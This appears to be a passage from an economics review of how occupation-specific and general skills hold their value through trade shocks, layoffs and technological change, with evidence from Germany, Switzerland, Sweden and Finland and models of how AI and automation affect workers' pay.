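Diverse workers moved slightly more often. Among 1,000 workers, one standard deviation more diversity is associated with about one additional move into a less AI-exposed occupation. The increase in all moves at a similar level is about the same, so most of the additional moves seem to have been into less exposed work. The data do not show whether these people were avoiding AI or happened to find a suitable job in an occupation where it can do less. Exposure is also measured by occupation, so the estimate does not capture which tasks a person does in the new job.

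The claim about adopting AI skills is weaker. Carpanelli and colleagues write that adoption is strongest near the frontier, and their simple averages rise with the frontier score. But in regressions that control for other differences, including how many skills a person lists, diversity and the frontier score are both associated with slightly less adoption. Specialisation is associated with about 0.1 percentage points more, which is a fairly large difference in proportion because few people added an AI skill (roughly 1 per cent or less in the chart for women).

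All these results are correlations among people who chose which skills to learn and which to list. Someone who wants a new job may first add skills from other fields to her profile. The diversity of her skills would then predict a move it hadn't helped her make. Carpanelli and colleagues allow for earlier profile activity, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it. LinkedIn also over-represents highly skilled workers and people who are active online, so the results may not hold for dairy technologists.

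### Specialised and diverse at once

On LinkedIn, average skill diversity rises with specialisation at first, then falls among the most specialised workers. Carpanelli and colleagues explain the fall using the example of radiologists, whose training takes so long that they have little time to learn other fields. At the less specialised end, general managers also have limited room for diversity, because most of the additional skills they might learn draw on the same broad abilities.

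It is less clear that combining depth with breadth brings extra benefits. Carpanelli and colleagues conclude that adaptability depends on this combination, mainly because the frontier score has the largest coefficients. But in the notes to their table, they describe only specialisation and diversity as standardised. If the frontier score runs from 0 to 1, its coefficients measure the difference between the lowest and highest possible scores, while the others measure a difference of one standard deviation. For every outcome, the frontier coefficient has the same sign as the diversity coefficient and is six to nine times as large, as a change of units would produce. A better test would be whether additional breadth helps deep specialists more than it helps other workers.

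Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner found that generic IT skills, such as managing data or searching for information online, reduced earnings losses after a layoff for workers with specific training but not for those with general training. Teaching these skills need not take up much of a specific trade's curriculum. They make up about 3 per cent of the content in the 61 Swiss curricula that include them.

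## Gains and losses when demand for an occupation changes

Training for a specific occupation is like putting most of one's savings into one company's shares. An investor can diversify, but a worker usually has one occupation at a time, so her return depends on whether demand for that occupation rises or falls. Most research on specific skills studies layoffs and plant closures, where demand has already fallen, so it can measure only losses. To judge the investment, researchers also need to know what happens to the same kinds of workers when demand rises.

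### German workers and trade with the East

*The value of specific skills in a globalized world* (Eggenberger, Janssen and Backes-Gellner, 2019) measures both gains and losses using the growth of German trade with Eastern Europe and China after the Iron Curtain fell. This trade was negligible until the end of the 1980s. German exports to these countries grew from about €18 billion in 1990 to about €70 billion in 2000, and imports grew by similar amounts. Imports reduce demand for workers who make competing goods, while exports raise it for workers who make the goods sold abroad.

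The main sample contains 1.29 million West German men aged 22 to 54 who had a stable full-time job in 1990. They chose their occupations before almost anyone expected the Iron Curtain to fall, so they cannot have picked general skills to protect themselves from this trade. Eggenberger and colleagues scored each occupation by its average skill distance from all jobs, using a skills database that the German employment agency compiles for career guidance. From here on, "very specific" means about one standard deviation above the mean score, as for medical-technical assistants, and "very general" means about one below, as for sales staff. The database dates from 2003, so the scores may be wrong for occupations that had changed a great deal since 1990.

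The predictions come from a version of Lazear's model in which exports bring workers more job offers and imports bring fewer. A worker's wage lies halfway between what she produces at her present firm and what she could produce at the best alternative, so a better offer raises her pay even if she stays. The specialist in the earlier example produces 0.68 at her own firm and at half of the others, and 0.32 at the rest. Her expected wage is 0.59 with one outside offer, 0.635 with two and about 0.66 with three, while the balanced worker's wage stays at 0.50.

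This prediction holds only if the change is unexpected. Workers who saw it coming would have chosen different skills, and their starting wages would already have reflected it.

Eggenberger and colleagues measured exposure to trade by region. They divided the growth in each industry's imports among regions in proportion to their shares of that industry's workers, then divided each region's total by its labour force. Suppose furniture imports rise by €1 billion, and a region has 5 per cent of Germany's furniture workers and a labour force of 50,000. Its share is €50 million, or €1,000 per worker. Everyone in the region counts as exposed, including a hairdresser whose customers work at the furniture factory.

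A simple comparison of regions could mislead. If Germans wanted more furniture, furniture imports and the pay of German furniture workers might rise together, and imports would look harmless. Eggenberger and colleagues therefore predicted German trade from Eastern Europe's and China's trade with eight other rich countries, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Growing sales of Polish furniture in Canada, for example, probably reflect changes in Poland, not in German demand. Trade with the other countries serves as an instrument, an outside influence used to predict exposure. This method would fail if demand had shifted in the same way in all the rich countries at once.

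The table gives total gains and losses over the ten years to 2000 as a percentage of annual pay in 1990. A loss of 12 per cent is therefore an average loss of 1.2 per cent of 1990 pay a year.

| | Very specific skills | Very general skills |
|---|---|---|
| Each €1,000 of added imports per worker | −12 | −6 |
| Each €1,000 of added exports per worker | +18 | +6 |
| Average region (imports +€2,958, exports +€2,675) | +12 | −2 |
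| Bodensee (imports +€3,600, exports +€5,150) | +49 | +8 |
| Bremerhaven (imports +€2,700, exports +€470) | −24 | −13 |

The men with very specific skills lost twice as much from imports as men with general skills and gained three times as much from exports. In the average region they came out well ahead, but their results varied more. They did far better in Bodensee, which has many small and medium-sized technology firms, and clearly worse in Bremerhaven, where unemployment is high.

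The two regional rows apply the estimated effects to each region's trade figures. Eggenberger and colleagues report somewhat different numbers (+50 and +20 for Bodensee, −28 and −18 for Bremerhaven), which do not quite follow from their estimates. The pattern is the same in both sets of numbers.

By these estimates, specific skills led to better earnings than general ones wherever exports grew more than about half as much as imports. This was easily true of Germany, whose trade with the East was nearly balanced. If imports had risen by €3,000 per worker and exports by only €1,000, men with very specific skills would have lost 18 per cent of a year's pay and men with very general skills 11 per cent. The average gain therefore depended on Germany's pattern of trade in the 1990s, and could have been a loss in a country that mainly imported from the East.

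This result is also for men only. A separate estimate for women found larger losses from imports and smaller gains from exports. For a region with average trade, it implies that women with very specific skills and women with very general skills both lost about 18 per cent of a year's pay, so specific skills gave them no advantage. The estimated gain from exports is imprecise for women, and gaps in their employment records make their earnings harder to measure.

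Most of the difference between specific and general workers seems to have come from pay rather than long spells without work. Among men with earnings in every year, the extra loss from imports and the extra gain from exports were the same size as in the full sample. These men are a favourable selection, since they all stayed in work.

How much workers gained or lost also depended on how skilled they were. Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum studied 2.4 million German manufacturing workers and found that highly skilled workers gained most from exports. Imports mostly hurt low-skilled workers, especially those with a lot of industry-specific skill.

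### How firm the trade results are

The estimated extra loss from imports for specific workers depends on the instrument. A simple regression without it finds almost no difference between specific and general workers when imports rise, and less than half the instrumented difference when exports rise. Eggenberger and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in measured regional trade and to shifts in German supply and demand, and note that other trade studies have similar gaps. Their explanation is plausible, but the gap leaves the direction of the effects more certain than their size. The 2022 revision, *The Value of Specific Skills under Shock*, again reports larger losses for specific workers when demand falls and much larger gains when it rises.

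Men with at least five years at their firm in 1990 account for the extra gains and losses from specific skills. For men with shorter tenure, the estimated differences are small and not statistically significant. Eggenberger and colleagues conclude that newer workers adjust more easily, but their sample has only 117,000 men with short tenure, compared with 1.17 million with long tenure. The short-tenure estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be as large as those for long-tenure men.

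Younger men lost more from imports than older men, although the paper's introduction describes them as suffering no negative consequences. For each €1,000 of added imports, men under 40 lost about 16 per cent of a year's pay if their skills were very specific and 13 per cent if they were very general. Men of 40 or older lost 6 per cent if their skills were very specific and gained about 2 per cent if they were very general. The extra loss from having specific skills was smaller among younger men, at about 3 percentage points compared with 8, but this difference between the age groups could be due to chance. Younger men also gained more from exports, by about 26 per cent if their skills were specific and 14 per cent if they were general.

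In the following decade, 2000 to 2010, the extra gains and losses from specific skills disappeared. The model predicts this when workers expect a change, and by then trade with the East was familiar. The effects of trade on all workers had also shrunk to about 30 per cent of their former size, because Chinese goods largely replaced goods that Germany already imported from Eastern Europe. But the effect of specificity shrank by more, so the smaller shock is probably not the whole explanation.

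Eggenberger and colleagues cite evidence that young Germans in regions hit by import competition in the 1990s chose apprenticeships with more specific skills, so workers with time to prepare don't necessarily choose general ones. The competition may have reduced the choice of training places and so pushed people into riskier occupations.

### Layoffs in Switzerland

Regional averages combine people who kept their jobs with people who lost them. Rinawi and colleagues followed only Swiss workers with vocational qualifications who were out of a job after a layoff between 2004 and 2009. A year later, about 61 per cent had work, 18 per cent were unemployed and 20 per cent had left the labour force.

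Workers whose occupation was one standard deviation more specific were 4 percentage points more likely to be unemployed after a year. They were 4.5 points less likely to be working in a different occupation but 3.2 points more likely to be back in their old one, so their chance of having any job was only 1.3 points lower. They were also 2.7 points less likely to have stopped looking for work, which accounts for the rest of the difference in unemployment. Rinawi and colleagues suggest that these workers keep looking because their old jobs paid well and so entitle them to higher benefits. Part of their longer unemployment may therefore come from continued searching, which would be less worrying than a lack of jobs.

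Among people who had found work, those from more specific occupations earned about 5 per cent more for each standard deviation of specificity. Rinawi and Backes-Gellner (2021) put this premium at about 9 per cent in the published version of the study, *Labour market transitions after layoffs*.

Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner appear to contradict this. They found that workers in highly specific occupations, such as dental technicians, had the largest earnings losses after involuntary job separations. But they compared each worker's earnings before and after the job loss, whereas Rinawi and colleagues compared the new wages of different workers.

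An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a dental technician and an office clerk are both laid off. The technician's monthly pay falls from 6,000 francs to 5,500 in her next job, and the clerk's from 5,000 to 4,900. The technician still earns 12 per cent more than the clerk, although she has lost 500 francs a month and the clerk only 100. The gap in losses is much wider if the technician is out of work for six months and the clerk for three, because the technician's earnings then fall by 54 per cent in the first year and the clerk's by about 27 per cent.

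Rinawi and colleagues infer that workers with specific skills who find a job lose less pay than others. Comparing pay levels cannot establish this, because workers with specific skills may have earned more to begin with, and the comparison does not appear to adjust for previous pay. It also leaves out everyone still unemployed after a year, a group in which workers with specific skills are more common.

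Comparing each worker with her own past therefore gives better evidence on the exit claim. The result agrees with Barany and Holzheu (2025), who compared equally skilled workers in France and the United States and found that specialisation tends to reduce what an unemployed worker can expect from searching for a job. Specialised workers had fewer suitable jobs to choose from, and eventually finding a better match did not seem to make up for this.

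Some of the disagreement may also come from how the two Swiss studies define skills. The career counsellors' list that Rinawi and colleagues used includes broad abilities such as fine motor skills and teamwork, so an occupation can count as specific on that list but not by its training curriculum. Running both comparisons with the same list would show how much this matters.

### Which IT skills help after a layoff

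Generic IT skills reduced the losses of workers in highly specific occupations, but expert IT skills did not. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner explain this by changing Lazear's formula, which adds up the values of a worker's skills. For example, skills worth 10 and 15 produce 25. In their version, expert IT skills are still added this way, but generic ones raise the value of the worker's other skills, so the total might be 35.

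A dental technician who has to leave her trade can use few of her skills in other jobs, so she has a lot to gain if generic IT skills make those few more productive. A logistics planner has less to gain because he can already use most of his skills in other jobs.

Older workers in highly specific occupations lost *more* if their occupation involved expert IT skills. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner suggest that these skills may have gone out of date, or may have narrowed the search for a new job. But they assumed that every worker had the skills in the current curriculum, so a man who trained in 1970 counts as knowing computer-aided design even if he never learned it. His losses could be large because employers in his own trade had started asking for a skill he lacked. If so, he needed more expert IT skill, so the finding is weak evidence against teaching it.

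The result for generic skills has a similar limit. People learn these skills during an apprenticeship, and the trades that teach data management may differ from other specific trades in ways that also help workers after a layoff. Comparing each worker with her own past does not remove these differences.

### When technology changes what an occupation requires

In the trade model, a worker's skills stay as useful as before and only the number of job offers changes. New technology can also change the skills her occupation requires. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured this for the United States using the skill requirements in online job advertisements, and attributed 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in a displaced worker's old occupation often required skills she did not have, so she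 moved to a lower-paying occupation where she could still use her old skills.

This matters especially for workers with specific skills, because the Swiss layoff data show that they recover mainly by returning to their old occupation. A trade shock leaves fewer jobs to return to, while a change in requirements can shut workers out of those jobs even if they still have every skill they trained for. Braxton and Taska did not compare workers with specific and general skills, so the larger loss for specific workers is an inference from the two studies together.

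Losses look much smaller in Sweden. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans, Graetz and colleagues, 2023) compared workers whose occupations later shrank with similar workers whose occupations did not. Military and school records of ability helped to control for differences between the groups. Occupational decline reduced average total earnings over the whole period from 1986 to 2013 by no more than 2 to 5 per cent. Workers who started out as the lowest paid in their occupation lost up to 8 to 11 per cent.

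The two results are compatible because Braxton and Taska studied only people who had lost their jobs, while the Swedish study covered everyone who had been in the declining occupation. If 10 in every 100 workers lose their jobs and 30 per cent of their later earnings, and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is only 3 per cent. Workers who cannot tell whether they will lose their jobs still risk the larger loss. Employment can also shrink gradually as people retire and firms don't replace them, in which case most of those already in the occupation keep their jobs.

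### Whether the extra pay covers the risk

Rinawi and colleagues interpret the higher pay of workers with specific skills as compensation for greater risk. In 1990, the third of the German men with the most specific skills earned about 8 per cent more than the third with the most general skills. The men with the most specific skills were also better educated, so their training itself probably raised their pay by less than 8 per cent.

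Even so, a small true premium for specific skills would have covered the average loss from trade. In Bremerhaven, men with very specific skills lost more over ten years than men with very general skills. The difference was 11 per cent of a year's pay, or about 1.1 per cent a year. A premium of 2 per cent a year would have more than covered it, and in regions like Bodensee, workers with specific skills would have received the premium on top of large gains.

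However, people who were forced out of their occupations lost much more than these regional averages show. Suppose again that a forced move lowers a general worker's earnings from 100 to 95 and leaves a specific worker earning 80. For different values of the specific worker's premium, the table gives the probability of a forced move above which general training is the better choice.

| Premium while in the occupation | Worker who cares only about average pay | Moderately risk-averse worker | Strongly risk-averse worker |
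|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 5 per cent | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 2 per cent | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

To avoid an even bet on gaining or losing 10 per cent of her pay, the moderately risk-averse worker would give up about 0.5 per cent of it, and the strongly risk-averse worker about 2.4 per cent. (Economists call these relative risk aversion of 1 and 5.)

The choice depends heavily on the size of the premium and hardly at all on moderate risk aversion. If the chance of a forced move is one in five, a premium of 10 per cent makes specific training worthwhile even for the strongly risk-averse worker, but a premium of 2 per cent is too small even for someone who ignores risk. Whether specific training is worth the risk therefore depends largely on how much of the observed premium comes from the training rather than from the ability of the people who choose it. The Swiss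 evidence on pay does not settle this, so nobody can say yet whether the average specific occupation pays enough.

The calculation assumes that a worker bears the whole loss. Unemployment insurance covers part of it, which should make specific training more attractive. Ahlquist and Ansell tested this in laboratory and online experiments in *Specific Skills, Unemployment Risk, and Insurance*. When unemployment insurance was more generous, participants invested more in specific skills that might become obsolete. They responded only weakly to the risk of unemployment, which suggests that people may not weigh the odds as carefully as the table assumes.

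The German men's premium also cannot have compensated them for the risk of Eastern trade, because their 1990 pay predates the shock. At most, it compensated them for risks already visible when they chose their occupations, such as normal fluctuations in an industry, so the gains in Bodensee and the losses in Bremerhaven were luck.

Using a long-running German household survey, Deborah Cobb-Clark and co-authors found that people who were more willing to take risks did more general work-related training. Attitudes to risk had no relationship with specific training, although people who dislike risk would be expected to do less of it if it were simply the riskier choice. The likely reason for the lack of a relationship is that, as Becker argued, employers share the cost of firm-specific training and so share the risk. A teenager choosing an apprenticeship in a narrow trade has much less of that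 protection, because no single employer has a stake in what her skills will be worth in twenty years.

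## Vocational and general education over a working life

Researchers mostly study how skills hold their value over a working life by comparing people with vocational and general education. Vocational education prepares students for a particular occupation, while general education teaches subjects such as mathematics and languages and often leads to university. A common hypothesis is that vocational education makes it easier to start work but leaves people less adaptable when technology changes. If so, vocational graduates would do better than general graduates at 20 but worse at 50.

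Human capital theory implies this only if vocational skills are specific and become obsolete quickly. If they were useful in most jobs, a worker whose occupation declined could use them in another. If they were specific but kept their value, she would have no reason to leave her occupation.

Suppose a vocational graduate earns 110, of which 85 comes from general skills and 25 from skills for her occupation, while a general graduate earns 100, all from general skills. If the occupational skills lose 5 per cent of their remaining value each year, the general graduate catches up after 10 years. At 2 per cent a year it takes 25 years, and at 1 per cent 51 years, which is longer than most careers. Vocational programmes also differ in how specific they are, so any single age at which the earnings advantage reverses is an average over very different trades.

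### A reversal in the middle of working life

*General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) tested the hypothesis with the International Adult Literacy Survey, which interviewed people aged 16 to 65 between 1994 and 1998 and tested their literacy. The main sample covers men who had finished secondary school and were no longer studying, in eleven countries with large vocational systems: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovenia and Switzerland. It excludes women because their employment had changed so much between generations.

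They estimated how the employment gap between the two groups changes with age. In their simplest estimate, the general graduates' employment rate minus the vocational graduates' rate, in percentage points, is

gap = −6.9 + 0.21 × (age − 16)

General graduates start 6.9 points behind vocational graduates, gain 2.1 points on them every ten years and catch up at about age 49. When the comparison also controls for literacy scores, which are higher among general graduates, they catch up at 54.

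The change with age was largest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many vocational students are apprentices. It did not appear in Chile, Italy, New Zealand and the United States, where few of the men had vocational schooling. A much larger German survey from 2006 gave a similar result. To rule out physical wear as the explanation, Hanushek and colleagues left out occupations in which most workers often stand. Among the remaining men, general graduates started 13.6 points behind, caught up at 43 and were 11.5 points ahead at 65. Their pay overtook vocational graduates' pay much earlier, at around 30.

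Many of the older men without jobs had stopped looking for one. When Hanushek and colleagues counted only men who were working or looking for work, the change with age shrank, and for the eleven countries combined it was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. They consider this test too strict because Germans who had been unemployed for a year could retire early at 60, so some men who could not find work count as retired. But the same rules may also have led men who could have kept working to retire, in which case the employment gap at older ages partly reflects pension policy.

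One study addressed early retirement by looking at plant closures in Austria, which workers do not choose. It matched 3,417 men who lost their jobs in the 1980s with 21,504 similar men who did not. Relative to these matched men, blue-collar workers who lost their jobs kept up their employment better than white-collar workers below the age of 50, but worse above it.

The Austrian records are weak evidence about education because they do not include schooling. Hanushek and colleagues used blue-collar work as a stand-in for vocational education. Almost no blue-collar workers had a clearly general education, but most white-collar workers also lacked one. About 13 per cent of white-collar workers had a clearly general education, or 46 per cent if schools that mix both types count as general. The comparison is therefore largely between manual and office workers. In a version that measured the fall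 in employment in percentage points, plant closures also reduced employment equally in the two groups above age 50.

### Different generations, different students

The survey interviewed each man once, so its older and younger men belong to different generations. The 60-year-olds went to school around 1950, when far fewer people had a general education. If general schools then took only the ablest pupils, their graduates would be more likely to be working at 60 whatever they had learned at school. As general education expanded and admitted more average pupils, this advantage would shrink among younger graduates. General graduates would then appear to do better with age in the survey even if no individual's prospects had changed.

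Hanushek and colleagues' method allows the two groups to differ in ability, provided the difference is the same in every generation. They found a somewhat smaller gap in literacy scores among younger men, so they adjusted for the scores. They also adjusted for the share of each generation in each track, and compared only men with similar scores, schooling and parents. The change with age remained after these steps. But the survey measured literacy in adulthood, after decades of work had affected it, and did not measure ambition or practical talent.

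Korber and Oesch (2019), in *Vocational versus general education*, used Swiss surveys from 1991 to 2014 and included only people born between 1954 and 1966, to avoid comparing generations. At 25, vocationally educated men were about 20 percentage points more likely to have a job than men with general education. This gap had almost closed by their early thirties, but the men with general education never overtook them. Among women, employment rates were similar in the two groups for most of their careers.

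Korber and Oesch found no late-career disadvantage in employment among people born between 1941 and 1953 either. Switzerland was one of the three countries where Hanushek and colleagues found the clearest reversal, so some of that reversal may have come from comparing different generations, or from including university graduates, whom Korber and Oesch left out.

The pay results did support the hypothesis. Men in the two groups earned about the same per hour at 25, but at 40 those with general education earned 12 per cent more. Women with general education already earned more at 25, and at 40 the gap was 13 per cent.

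Part of this gap may reflect who was in the general group. Only 9 per cent of the generation had a general upper-secondary certificate and nothing higher, compared with 46 per cent who had a vocational one. Most people with a general certificate go on to university, so many of the 9 per cent may have studied there for years without graduating. The gap seems to disappear at higher levels of education. *The labour market returns to vocational education over the life course* (Korber, 2019) found similar employment and pay for people with vocational and general tertiary qualifications.

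Skills going out of date do not explain the Swiss results well. Vocational workers' pay stayed nearly flat after 30 while they kept their jobs, whereas general graduates' pay kept rising. That would also happen if general graduates learned more after leaving school. In the literacy survey, 37 per cent of men with general education had received career-related training in the past year, compared with 30 per cent of those with vocational education, and in the apprenticeship countries the difference grew with age. Hanushek and colleagues acknowledge that general education may only make later training cheaper, which would help its graduates even if technology did not change.

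### Swedish brothers and sisters

In *Earnings over the Life Course*, Golsteyn and Stenberg (2017) used Swedish records to follow people who started a two-year upper-secondary programme between 1971 and 1979. The records cover their earnings from 1978 to 2011, which is most of their careers. Some programmes were vocational and others general, but neither type qualified students for ordinary university courses. The comparison therefore largely removes the advantage general schooling has as a route to a degree.

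Golsteyn and Stenberg compared siblings of the same sex to allow for family background, and adjusted for school grades at 15. The table gives the earnings of vocational students relative to general students, as a percentage of average earnings at the same age.

| | Men, 18–21 | Men, 39–48 | Women, 18–21 | Women, 39–48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +14.8 | −16.8 | +11.1 | −8.8 |
| Siblings, adjusted for grades | +11.7 | −7.1 | +10.9 | −4.7 |

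In both comparisons, vocational students earn more than general students early on and less later, so this study supports the hypothesis. The adjustments roughly halve the later disadvantage but hardly change the early lead, which suggests that differences between the students matter more later in life. The men's early lead came mainly from working more, since vocational and general students with steady jobs earned about the same at first.

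Golsteyn and Stenberg do not claim that the programmes caused the reversal, but they argue that any other cause would have to raise vocational students' earnings early on and lower them later. Impatience could do this, since a teenager who wants money soon may choose a trade, work long hours at 19 and put less effort into training that would raise her earnings at 40.

The position of vocational workers also worsened among men, but not among women, when Sweden went into a deep recession in the early 1990s. The result for men fits the idea that general skills protect people when demand shifts.

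### Applicants just above and below a cut-off

Finland's admissions system comes closer to an experiment. Pupils list up to five programmes, and oversubscribed programmes admit those with the highest scores, based mainly on school grades. Silliman and Virtanen (2021), in *Labor market returns to vocational secondary education*, studied people who left compulsory school between 1996 and 2000 and applied to both vocational and general programmes. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, but many ended up in different types of school.

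On average, Finnish pupils who took general education overtook vocational ones in earnings at about 28, and by 33 they earned €31,500 a year compared with €27,500. But for applicants near the admission cut-offs, vocational education raised annual income at 33 by about €1,800, or 6 per cent, with no evidence that the gain was shrinking. Silliman and Virtanen estimate that the gain was nearly 25 per cent for applicants who had ranked a vocational programme first, who made up less than a tenth of the sample.

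Vocational schooling did not make these applicants less likely to earn a degree; about 30 per cent did so with or without it. It also did not lead them into jobs with more routine tasks, which are easier to automate.

The Finnish study's cut-off estimates end when the applicants are 33, and the employment reversals in the literacy survey came at 49 or later, so the study can't rule out a late reversal in employment. Its evidence on earnings is stronger, because earnings had already reversed by 33 in the German data and among Swedish siblings.

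Silliman and Virtanen calculated that vocational education would lower these applicants' lifetime income only if the gain turned immediately into a loss of €2,000 a year that lasted until 65, and even then only at a discount rate below 5 per cent. They consider this highly unlikely. A loss of €2,000 is about 7 per cent of what the applicants earned at 33, the same size as the loss Golsteyn and Stenberg found for Swedish men in their forties. Such a loss is therefore possible later in the applicants' careers, but it would have to start well before age 40 to cancel the gain.

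The Finnish results apply to pupils with middling grades who would consider either track, and may not hold for the ablest pupils, who mostly apply only to general schools. Heinesen and Lange (2024), in *Vocational versus General Upper Secondary Education and Earnings*, also found that the effect of vocational education varies a great deal between people in Denmark. They compared pupils who lived at different distances from each type of school and projected their earnings to age 40. People tended to choose the track that paid better for them, so the average effect is a poor guide for any one student.

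School reforms that added general education have not produced clear gains either. In 1973, Romania raised the general schooling required for entry to vocational school from eight years to ten. Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches found no difference in employment or earnings at ages 33 to 44 between men educated before and after the change. Romania was moving from communism to a market economy during those years, so adaptable workers should have had an advantage. Golsteyn and Stenberg suggest that general education may help workers only where employers continue to train them. About 10 per cent of Romanian workers received on-the-job training in 2002, compared with some 60 per cent in Sweden.

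### Choosing an apprenticeship after ChatGPT

All these students chose their schooling before generative AI. In *This time it's different*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2025) found that young people's searches for apprenticeships in Switzerland fell after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the 2023 version, they found larger falls for occupations that involve a lot of cognitive work or demand strong language skills, and for those that experts had earlier thought safer from automation. The size of the fall did not depend on how routine the work was.

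Teenagers therefore seem to have turned away from the occupations that earlier advice about automation would have recommended. Searches measure interest rather than signed contracts, and a teenager who stops looking for a commercial apprenticeship may choose another trade or a general school. If many change track for this reason, future vocational graduates will differ from earlier ones, and it will again be hard to separate the effect of a programme from differences in who chose it.

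### Why countries differ

Dirk Krueger and Krishna Kumar argued in 2004 that the value of general education depends on how fast technology changes. In their model, general education costs more to acquire but lets workers operate new technologies, so firms adopt more new technologies when more workers have a general education. A country that favours vocational education therefore grows more slowly than one that favours general education, and the gap widens as new technologies arrive faster. They suggested that Europe's emphasis on vocational education worked well in the 1960s and 1970s but held back growth in the information age.

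Hanushek and colleagues used a similar idea to explain differences in lifetime earnings. They estimate that general education raised lifetime earnings, relative to vocational education, by 24 per cent in Germany and 6 per cent in Denmark, while vocational education had an 8 per cent advantage in Switzerland. Income per head grew by 1.1 per cent a year in Switzerland between 1970 and 2000, compared with 2.2 per cent in Germany and 2.1 per cent in Denmark. Slower growth may mean that skills went out of date more slowly. But the estimates for Germany and Denmark differ widely even though the two countries grew at almost the same rate, and three countries are too few to test the idea. The lifetime figures also depend on the gap in employment at the start of careers, which Hanushek and colleagues admit they could not measure as reliably as its change with age.

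Countries may differ less than these figures suggest. Andrea Forster, Thijs Bol and Herman van de Werfhorst found in a more recent international survey that general graduates overtook vocational graduates in employment at about age 45 for men and 36 for women, with no significant differences between countries. The absence of a reversal in countries like the United States may also reflect poor data, because many people there could not say which type of schooling they had.

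Social protection may also help explain why countries differ. Margarita Estevez-Abe, Torben Iversen and David Soskice argued in 2001 that workers invest in specific skills only if something protects the investment, and that different skills need different protection. Workers with firm-specific skills need rules or customs that make layoffs rare, as in Japan's large firms. Workers whose skills are useful to many firms in an industry can still use them after a layoff, but need unemployment benefits that last long enough for them to find another job that uses those skills, as in Denmark. Germany offers both kinds of protection. The United States offers little of either, so general skills are the safer choice there.

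In the earlier example, a specific bundle of skills pays 110, or 80 after a forced move, and a general one pays 100, or 95 after a forced move. The two break even when the probability of a forced move is 0.4. If insurance covers a third of every loss, the loss falls from 30 to 20 for the worker with specific skills and from 5 to about 3 for the one with general skills. The break-even probability rises to 0.6, before counting the taxes or contributions that pay for the insurance. Ahlquist and Ansell's experiments with unemployment insurance support this part of the argument.

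It is harder to show that protection led countries to their present mix of skills. Workers and employers who have already invested in specific skills have good reason to campaign for protection, so the mix of skills could instead have led to the protection. Estevez-Abe, Iversen and Soskice themselves thought that employers who needed specific skills had helped to build welfare states.

Etienne Wasmer (2006) made a related argument about firing costs, such as severance pay and legal procedures. These costs make jobs last longer, so workers have more time to earn a return on skills that only their present job rewards. In Lazear's terms, firing costs raise *p*, the chance of staying, and so encourage lopsided bundles of skills. This works well while jobs are stable. But when a large shock destroys many jobs at once, the displaced workers have skills that few other employers want, and the economy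 adjusts more slowly than one where people had always expected to move.

Apprenticeships are very common in Denmark and Switzerland even though employers there can dismiss workers fairly easily, so firing costs cannot explain their popularity. Apprentices in these countries learn skills that many firms value. They need a good supply of similar jobs, or benefits while they look for one, more than they need protection from dismissal. If technology removes the need for the skill, similar jobs and benefits don't help for long.

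## How automation changes the value of a set of skills

People use the word "automation" for four ways technology can change the value of a worker's skills. A machine may take over a task, so the remaining tasks become a larger part of the job. A technology may simplify a task, making it easier for people to do. A skill may go out of date because employers want a newer one. Or the occupation may shrink, leaving fewer jobs that use the skill. One technology can do all four at once, but each harms and helps different people.

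### Four events in one example

The job in the earlier example gives skill A a weight of 0.8 and skill B a weight of 0.2. A specialist with the bundle (0.8, 0.2) earns 0.68 there and would earn 0.50 on average elsewhere. The table compares her with a worker who has the opposite bundle, using a hypothetical example of each event.

| Event | What changes | Pay of A-specialist (0.8, 0.2) | Pay of B-specialist (0.2, 0.8) |
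|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Machines take over A work | The weight on A falls to 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Simplification | Everyone can do the A work as if they had at least 0.6 of A | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Skills go out of date | A quarter of each worker's A no longer counts | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| The occupation shrinks | The worker has to move | 0.50 on average | 0.50 on average |

When machines take over enough A work to halve its weight in the job from 0.80 to 0.40, the A-specialist's pay falls below the 0.50 she could earn elsewhere. She then has a reason to leave, and the B-specialist has a reason to apply for her job. A balanced worker earns 0.50 before and after. If the weights are shares of working time, machines have to take over five-sixths of the A work to halve A's weight, which leaves about 0.13 of A beside 0.20 of B.

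This calculation leaves out the output gained from automation. A worker who spends less time on A can produce more in a day, and some of that gain may raise her pay. The job would have to pay 14 per cent more for the same skills for the A-specialist to earn as much as she could elsewhere, and 55 per cent more for her to earn 0.68 again.

Simplification leaves the A-specialist as productive as before but doubles what the B-specialist can produce. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Uber drivers, who no longer need to know a city's streets because they have satellite navigation. The A-specialist is harmed later, when newcomers compete with her. If they push down the price of the work by 10 per cent, her pay falls to 0.61.

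Skills can go out of date without any fall in demand for that kind of skill. In the example, a newly trained A-specialist would still earn 0.68. David Deming and Kadeem Noray (2020) measured how the skills in US job advertisements changed between 2007 and 2019 and compared this with graduates' earnings. Graduates in computer science, engineering and business began with a large pay advantage that shrank rapidly with experience, and many moved out of the fastest-changing occupations. Their degrees had taught specific skills that were new at the time. A worker in this position can recover by learning the new version of the skill, while a worker whose task a machine now does gains nothing from doing that task better.

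In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas argues that whether automation shrinks an occupation depends partly on how much more people buy when the price falls and on how many tasks the job contains. If AI halves the labour in each legal contract, the number of lawyers writing contracts stays the same only if clients order twice as many. If a job consists of a single task and a machine can do it, the worker has no other tasks to concentrate on, which is why Imas thinks people should worry more about trucking and warehousing.

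### When the remaining tasks gain weight

Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate how individual workers' pay would change if language models took over much of the work they can do. They study job transformation, a change in the mix of tasks within a job. The earlier version, Freund and Mann (2025), gives the example of weavers, who kept working in large numbers after power looms arrived but spent more of their time fixing mechanical faults and tending several looms.

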